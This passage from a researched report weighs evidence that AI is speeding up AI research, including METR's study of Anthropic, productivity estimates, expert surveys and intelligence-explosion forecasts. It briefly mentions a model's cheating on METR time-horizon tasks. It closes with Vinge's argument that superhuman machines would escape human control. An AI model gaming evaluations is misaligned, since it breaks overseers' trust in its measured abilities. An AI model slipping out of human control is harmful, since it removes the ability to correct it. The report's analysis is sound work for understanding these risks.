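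For an intelligence explosion, it matters which test is more like the work that drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work is open-ended. Karpathy's agent and the gains from filtering training data suggest that a lot of progress comes from improving a known score by trial and error, which models now do very well. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they measured to just two innovations, one of them the transformer. A loop that was good only at trial and error might speed up for a while and then stall for lack of new ideas like the transformer.

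### From single tasks to a whole laboratory

None of these experiments measures how much AI speeds up an entire laboratory. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent choosing questions and interpreting results, 30 writing code and 50 running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 73 days. If AI also makes the experiments 2.3 times as efficient, the project takes about 45 days, so it is only 2.2 times as fast overall despite large improvements to most of the work.

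Experiments at AI companies also differ from those in TasteVal, where scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and each attempt runs one experiment at a time on one chip. Companies run many experiments at once, some on thousands of chips. More chips let a company try more ideas in each round, but they don't give it more rounds to learn from. A model that is good at using a series of small experiments may be better or worse at planning one large batch than its skill with small experiments suggests.

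Jaffe and Sherburn tried to close this gap by adding the improvement in taste to Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration. They assumed that taste would improve as fast in a real laboratory as in TasteVal. If AI directed all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these calculations naive extrapolations.

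The tests may also understate what a laboratory could do. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could run about 32 attempts for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best. To learn what companies gain, outsiders need evidence from inside them, such as success rates on OpenAI's internal tasks and the speed-ups that staff report. Reported speed-ups should be treated with caution, because programmers in the 2025 trial felt faster while they were working more slowly.

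## Evidence from inside AI companies

Staff at an AI company know how fast its unreleased models are improving, how much compute went into each one and how much of the work AI did, while outsiders usually have to guess. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

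### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

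METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely. Research gets harder over time and progress depends on growing compute, so doubling the pace would have required a large increase in other inputs. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

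chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, a model one unit above it 73% of the time, and a model two units above it 88% of the time. Researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Ability scores can keep rising after models master the older tests, as long as somebody adds harder ones.

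Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged the overall speedup to be "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Index scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so doubling their pace is equivalent to doubling the exponential growth rate of compute. If a developer's effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, scores rising 1.9 times as fast would correspond to growth of about 80-fold a year (10^1.9).

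The figure of 1.9 compares average speeds in two periods. It is evidence that progress sped up, but an intelligence explosion would require progress to keep speeding up. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

### How far the doubling depends on the data

The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

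Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the internal models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old speed, though he accepts that this was once a reasonable reading. The public models alone are consistent with it. The jump would be Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic placed 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out shortly afterwards and was only one point above the same trend.

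Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The lower estimates show that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty, but they don't make a doubling unlikely.

The estimated speed-up falls to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities. If Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was about a third higher than measured, the same recent progress would amount to a speed-up of only 1.4. Alternatively, rivals may train their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the earlier frontier look more advanced than it was and the 1.4 estimate too low. A third possibility is that Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals did. Only the last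 two explanations are consistent with a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

METR gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Public benchmarks

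In April 2026, Epoch AI used public data to look for an acceleration in AI capabilities. It used four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test. This penalises a flexible curve that follows past results closely but predicts badly.

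A single straight line fit three of the four measures poorly. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the growth rate was still rising.

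WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI could do little AI research, so a new method found mostly by people can double the pace of progress without any feedback loop. METR's baseline period includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a further doubling after October 2025. Another discovery of that size might explain it, but only someone with access to Anthropic could check whether there was one.

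### Why METR credits AI

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) considers the obvious rival explanation for the leap in early 2026, a one-off rise in training compute. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, but METR had the company's records and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Compute still contributed to the progress, but it can't explain a change of pace if training compute grows by the same factor every year, because it then adds roughly the same number of points each year. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute produced nearly half of the gains for leading models generally. If that was also true of the earlier gains here, and compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, everything else must now contribute about 2.6 times as much as before.

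Some of that increase came from people. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that AI had given them no significant help. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain.

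On that guess, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so AI by itself has not doubled the pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI's 80% share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no strong sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The worst bottlenecks also might not be visible yet, since even the pessimistic estimate from American manufacturing, described earlier, capped research speed at about six times the old level, and Anthropic is well below that.

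### Speeding up research without doing it alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and rarely carries out projects by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. OpenAI's 2026 data on research acceleration are consistent with the staff's account. Its models completed 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without help, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes.

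That seems very short compared with the 11.3-hour time horizon METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's measure requires success only half the time and uses self-contained tasks that are easy to score. Research inside a company often depends on knowing about earlier experiments and what colleagues want.

A model this unreliable can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives it a 15-minute task and spends three minutes checking the result. The model fails 14% of the time, and the researcher then does the task by hand. The average time is 3 + 0.14 × 15, or 5.1 minutes, so the researcher finishes these tasks almost three times as fast.

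If the model had to complete 20 such tasks in a row with nobody checking, and failures were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. METR's doubling and OpenAI's short horizon are therefore compatible. AI can make researchers much faster when they check its work, even though it can't yet replace them.

The same example suggests that automation could arrive with little warning. If the success rate rose from 86% to 99%, the researcher's average time would fall only from 5.1 minutes to about 3.2, because nearly all the remaining time would be spent checking. But the chance of completing 20 tasks without a mistake would rise from 5% to 82%. Naam's low estimate of the loop's strength, which relies partly on failures at short tasks, could quickly become outdated.

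### Eight times as much code

The best-known figure from inside an AI company is that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. It comes from *When AI builds itself*, which was written by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody thinks that this made research eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what it does imply. He began with a standard formula:

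research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This version assumes that code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tested how much the answer depends on this assumption by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between code and other work.

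| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes, because the amount of code depends on how long people choose to spend coding as well as on how fast they do it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same increase. Kwa thinks the coding speed-up is below 23 times, which implies that σ is at least 0.5.

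The calculation depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure is an overstatement, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks for which they could use AI. If the true value is 1.83, Kwa's rough central value, Anthropic's real output of code rose only 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, a researcher's output rises 1.84- to 2.08-fold.

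Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase in code per person. It was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier.

A harder objection is that researchers now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. People at METR, for instance, have built tools that diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another. Writing code with AI is also fun, so researchers may do more of it than is useful. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

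Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. It leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or interpreting results. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple calculation would give 3.22 instead of 2.83.

Research also needs compute, so Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which the speed of R&D is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers makes R&D 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require a gain of about 3.5-fold. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its pace of progress even as its engineers produced several times as much code.

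The rule can also be used to estimate productivity from the speed of progress. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast, as METR's guess of 80% implies, researchers would need to be about 2.4 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's estimate. This agreement gives both estimates some support, but Kwa's is for the spring, while METR's is for October, when Anthropic had better models.

### What staff say about their own speed

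Staff report much larger gains. In a survey that the LessWrong user wunan discusses, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 said it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. By March 2026, the median among Anthropic's staff was four. The Indian Express reports that in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

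If researchers were 12 times as productive, progress would be 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's rule. The top of METR's range is lower than that, so the self-reports are probably too high.

METR regards the October figures from informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the wording may have influenced the replies, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly.

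The question itself also has a problem. Someone might use AI to finish in an hour a job that would take 12 hours by hand, but gain little if the job was worth only an hour's effort.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect full automation much sooner. The post calls for an outside group to run the surveys and publish the results. It favors surveying a small group of employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, rather than a representative sample of staff. Their answers would still have to be converted into an estimate for the whole company.

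The growth in the answers may be more informative than their level. If staff always exaggerate by about the same factor, a rise from four to 12 in seven months is a real threefold gain. But the March figure was a median and the October figure was an average, and different people may have replied, so even the trend is uncertain.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its own assessment, a 186-page document covering February to July 2026, just as METR's work was starting. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

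The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

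METR said that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No measure of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so a company that relies on such a threshold has to decide in advance how to treat results close to it.

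In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Such a speedup seems to have happened by October.

### The case against METR's conclusion

Critics' most basic complaint is that they can't check the work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the removed evidence, but it accepts that the public must trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

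Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make the findings harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

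His reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace would be very useful to its rivals. The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders can challenge the benchmark trend fairly easily, because METR published its estimate, the interval and the results of other analyses. METR's views on AI's share and on bottlenecks depend much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it.

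Another objection is that Anthropic may have accelerated by spending more, if its research budget grew faster than its pace of progress did. If spending triples while the pace doubles, each unit of progress costs 1.5 times as much, which fits Garicano and Imas's finding that AI progress has accelerated but become more expensive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

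This objection is compatible with METR's result and mainly concerns whether the acceleration can last. An acceleration that depends on ever-faster growth in spending will end when investors and customers stop paying for it. However, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year by Todd's figures, so revenue from better AI may be funding part of the extra spending, as in the economic loop that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled.

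Critics also point out that the gains may be limited to tasks with checkable answers. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments and still write a bad paper. METR's figure therefore doesn't show that Claude is improving twice as fast at choosing research questions. The doubling might apply only to work that improves a known score, although much AI research is work of that kind.

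Revenue is a possible check on test scores, since customers pay for much more than the tests measure. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth could have sped up without any company accelerating, because faster-growing companies become a larger part of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts ten times as large and the two grow 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

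## Surveys and forecasts

Existing data can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration will continue or turn into an intelligence explosion. Researchers have tried to answer this question by polling experts and by building models in which many inputs are educated guesses.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. AI Impacts wrote to more than 18,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. It asked some of them about an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The 299 people who answered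 rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even", as it had been in 2016 and 2022. Other respondents were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a median chance of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and 80% within thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that the median researcher didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

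The question was about technology in general, so a researcher who expected a fast explosion confined to software might have answered "unlikely". Small changes in wording also had large effects. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but not until 2116 when it asked about every occupation. Because the answers depend so much on wording, readers can't use them to tell a 40% chance from a 60% one.

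Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents knew AI well but had no special skill at forecasting. The respondents listed solving a Millennium Prize problem among the few tasks that would probably take AI more than ten years, but AI solved one of these problems in three years.

Researchers also disagreed about how fast they wanted AI to advance. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% chose the current speed.

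AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer panel of experts, who were asked about three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would eventually judge the "rapid" scenario the closest match to reality. This figure is a prediction about the panel's opinion, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected its report after a critic pointed out the difference.

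### A threefold acceleration

In 2025 the same institute and METR ran a pilot study, reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, on a more precise question. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period to meet the condition.

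The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave new estimates, supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Kirgis and colleagues' six-day study is the closest to that test so far, and the agents in it failed.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but their estimates did not converge. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention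 to impede such events.

There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different. The threshold may be closer than it looks, because METR measured Anthropic's doubling against 2024 and 2025, when AI was already improving faster than in most of the pilot's baseline period. To count, however, the faster growth would have to start by the beginning of 2027 and average three times the old rate for two years.

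### How fast an explosion would be

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated a roughly 60% chance that, once AI automates AI research, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%.

In their model, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each one thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. They ran the model many times with inputs from these ranges:

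| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Software gains left before the limit | a millionfold to 10¹⁶-fold | – |

The initial speed-up largely determines Davidson and Houlden's results. They assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of progress to match three years of overall progress. A sixfold speed-up would achieve that in a year even if research got no faster afterwards. Under their assumptions, the chance that the initial speed-up is greater than six is 60%, the same as their headline figure. The chance that it is greater than 20, which would give ten years of overall progress in one, is 17%, close to the 18% in their simulations. Runs that accelerate after the initial jump and runs that slow down seem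 roughly to cancel out.

Davidson and Houlden's 60% is therefore mostly a forecast of a one-off jump rather than of self-reinforcing growth. The evidence for the size of that jump is thin. One of their sources is a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from twofold to twentyfold. If compute limits AI research as severely as the estimate from American manufacturing suggests, the speed-up could never get much above sixfold. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

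### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years, though many readers took the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time the team published. The most likely year can come well before the median if a forecaster also thinks the event could take decades.

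Their group, the AI Futures Project, later described a more detailed model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI will improve after that.

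The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's, mostly because the group had corrected its methods. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three. In 38% of the simulations, better research judgement alone was enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so fast progress also needed more compute or better coding.

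The dates depended heavily on how METR's time horizon would grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected each doubling to be easier than the last, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

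In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method that depends less on that assumption. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If uplift was only 1.04 in August 2026, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to the spring of 2030.

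Methods based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project admits they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts again in November 2026 in response to METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect AI to become able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

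This is a large change to base on one study of one company. The forecasters believe AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, but the same calculation gives only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range. Todd had estimated an effect of that size in the spring, and noted that the AI Futures model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, put the start of an explosion about two years after the effect reached that level.

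### Forecasts from inside the companies

The most specific forecast by an insider is from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who made it on 4 May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He puts the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect this to happen in 2026. He told Axios (*Intelligence explosion*, 2026) that a person could ask such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do the whole job alone.

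Clark argues mainly from public benchmarks. On one Anthropic test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI was weaker at post-training other models, where the best systems scored 25–28% against 51% for human researchers.

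Clark thinks most AI research consists of scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can do much of this without brilliant ideas. He chose 2028 over 2027 because some of the work does need creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. AI's mathematical results since May weaken that reason, although he had warned that mathematics might be unusually easy for AI. If what he forecast has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw.

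Clark's company could benefit if investors believe him, but outsiders can check most of his evidence. Company targets are less informative. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail to reach it.

### The record so far

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with what happened. Most of them had a professional or academic background in AI, and half expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030.

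| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
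| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted results on the research and mathematics benchmarks well, but they predicted only about half of the actual revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure.

Several forecasts for 2026 were too low. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. A forecaster at Redwood Research wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that new models had exceeded his expectations twice in a row. METR hadn't expected to find a clear acceleration at Anthropic.

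*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August their estimate had risen to 70–90%. The scenario correctly predicted the rise of AI coding in early 2026, but it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, and it overestimated public attention to AI.

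Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thought it reasonable to expect AI to complete tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. It may never be clear whether she was right, because estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

The forecasters' revisions show how uncertain the dates are. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. His median for the slightly weaker Automated Coder was 2032 in December 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed it to mid-2030. By November he expected AI to replace researchers as well as coders in 2027. Plans based on these forecasts should allow for errors of several years in either direction.

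### Judging something that has never happened

Forecasters learn from feedback, and nobody has had feedback on forecasts of an intelligence explosion. A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't help much in deciding whose forecasts of an explosion to trust. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's scores and still disagree about what will happen once AI does AI research.

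Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which works badly when there are no similar events. People who study AI know more about how an intelligence explosion might work, but many chose the field because they already thought one was possible. The gap between 0.5% and 18% in the pilot may reflect these starting points as much as any evidence.

The forecasts also share many sources. Davidson and Houlden used interviews that the *AI 2027* team had conducted with AI researchers, and the AI Futures group drew on Anthropic's staff surveys and later on METR's study. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

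Expert judgement is more useful for finding out which evidence would change people's minds. The pilot showed that success at month-long research projects would bring the two groups much closer on whether AI progress will accelerate. In Davidson and Houlden's model, much depends on the initial speed-up. Ho and Whitfill propose trials that could help to estimate it.

The forecasts with the earliest dates also leave out any decision to slow down. Since August, AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it had not been clear about this, and its forecasters had made different assumptions. If governments or companies slowed AI development, the forecasters could be right about the technology and an explosion still might not come in 2027.

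## Arguments about whether the pace can be controlled

Forecasts that leave out a deliberate slowdown are a good guide only if nobody achieves one. Many writers have argued that nobody can, because whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't.

### The case that nobody controls the pace

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the classic version of the argument that the pace can't be controlled in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought competition would defeat safety rules built into superhuman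 machines, because rules strict enough to work would make the machines less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

But Vinge also thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If he is right, its builder wouldn't get the advantage that is supposed to drive the race. His argument works better for earlier models, which still serve their owners, and for competitors who think they could control even that machine.

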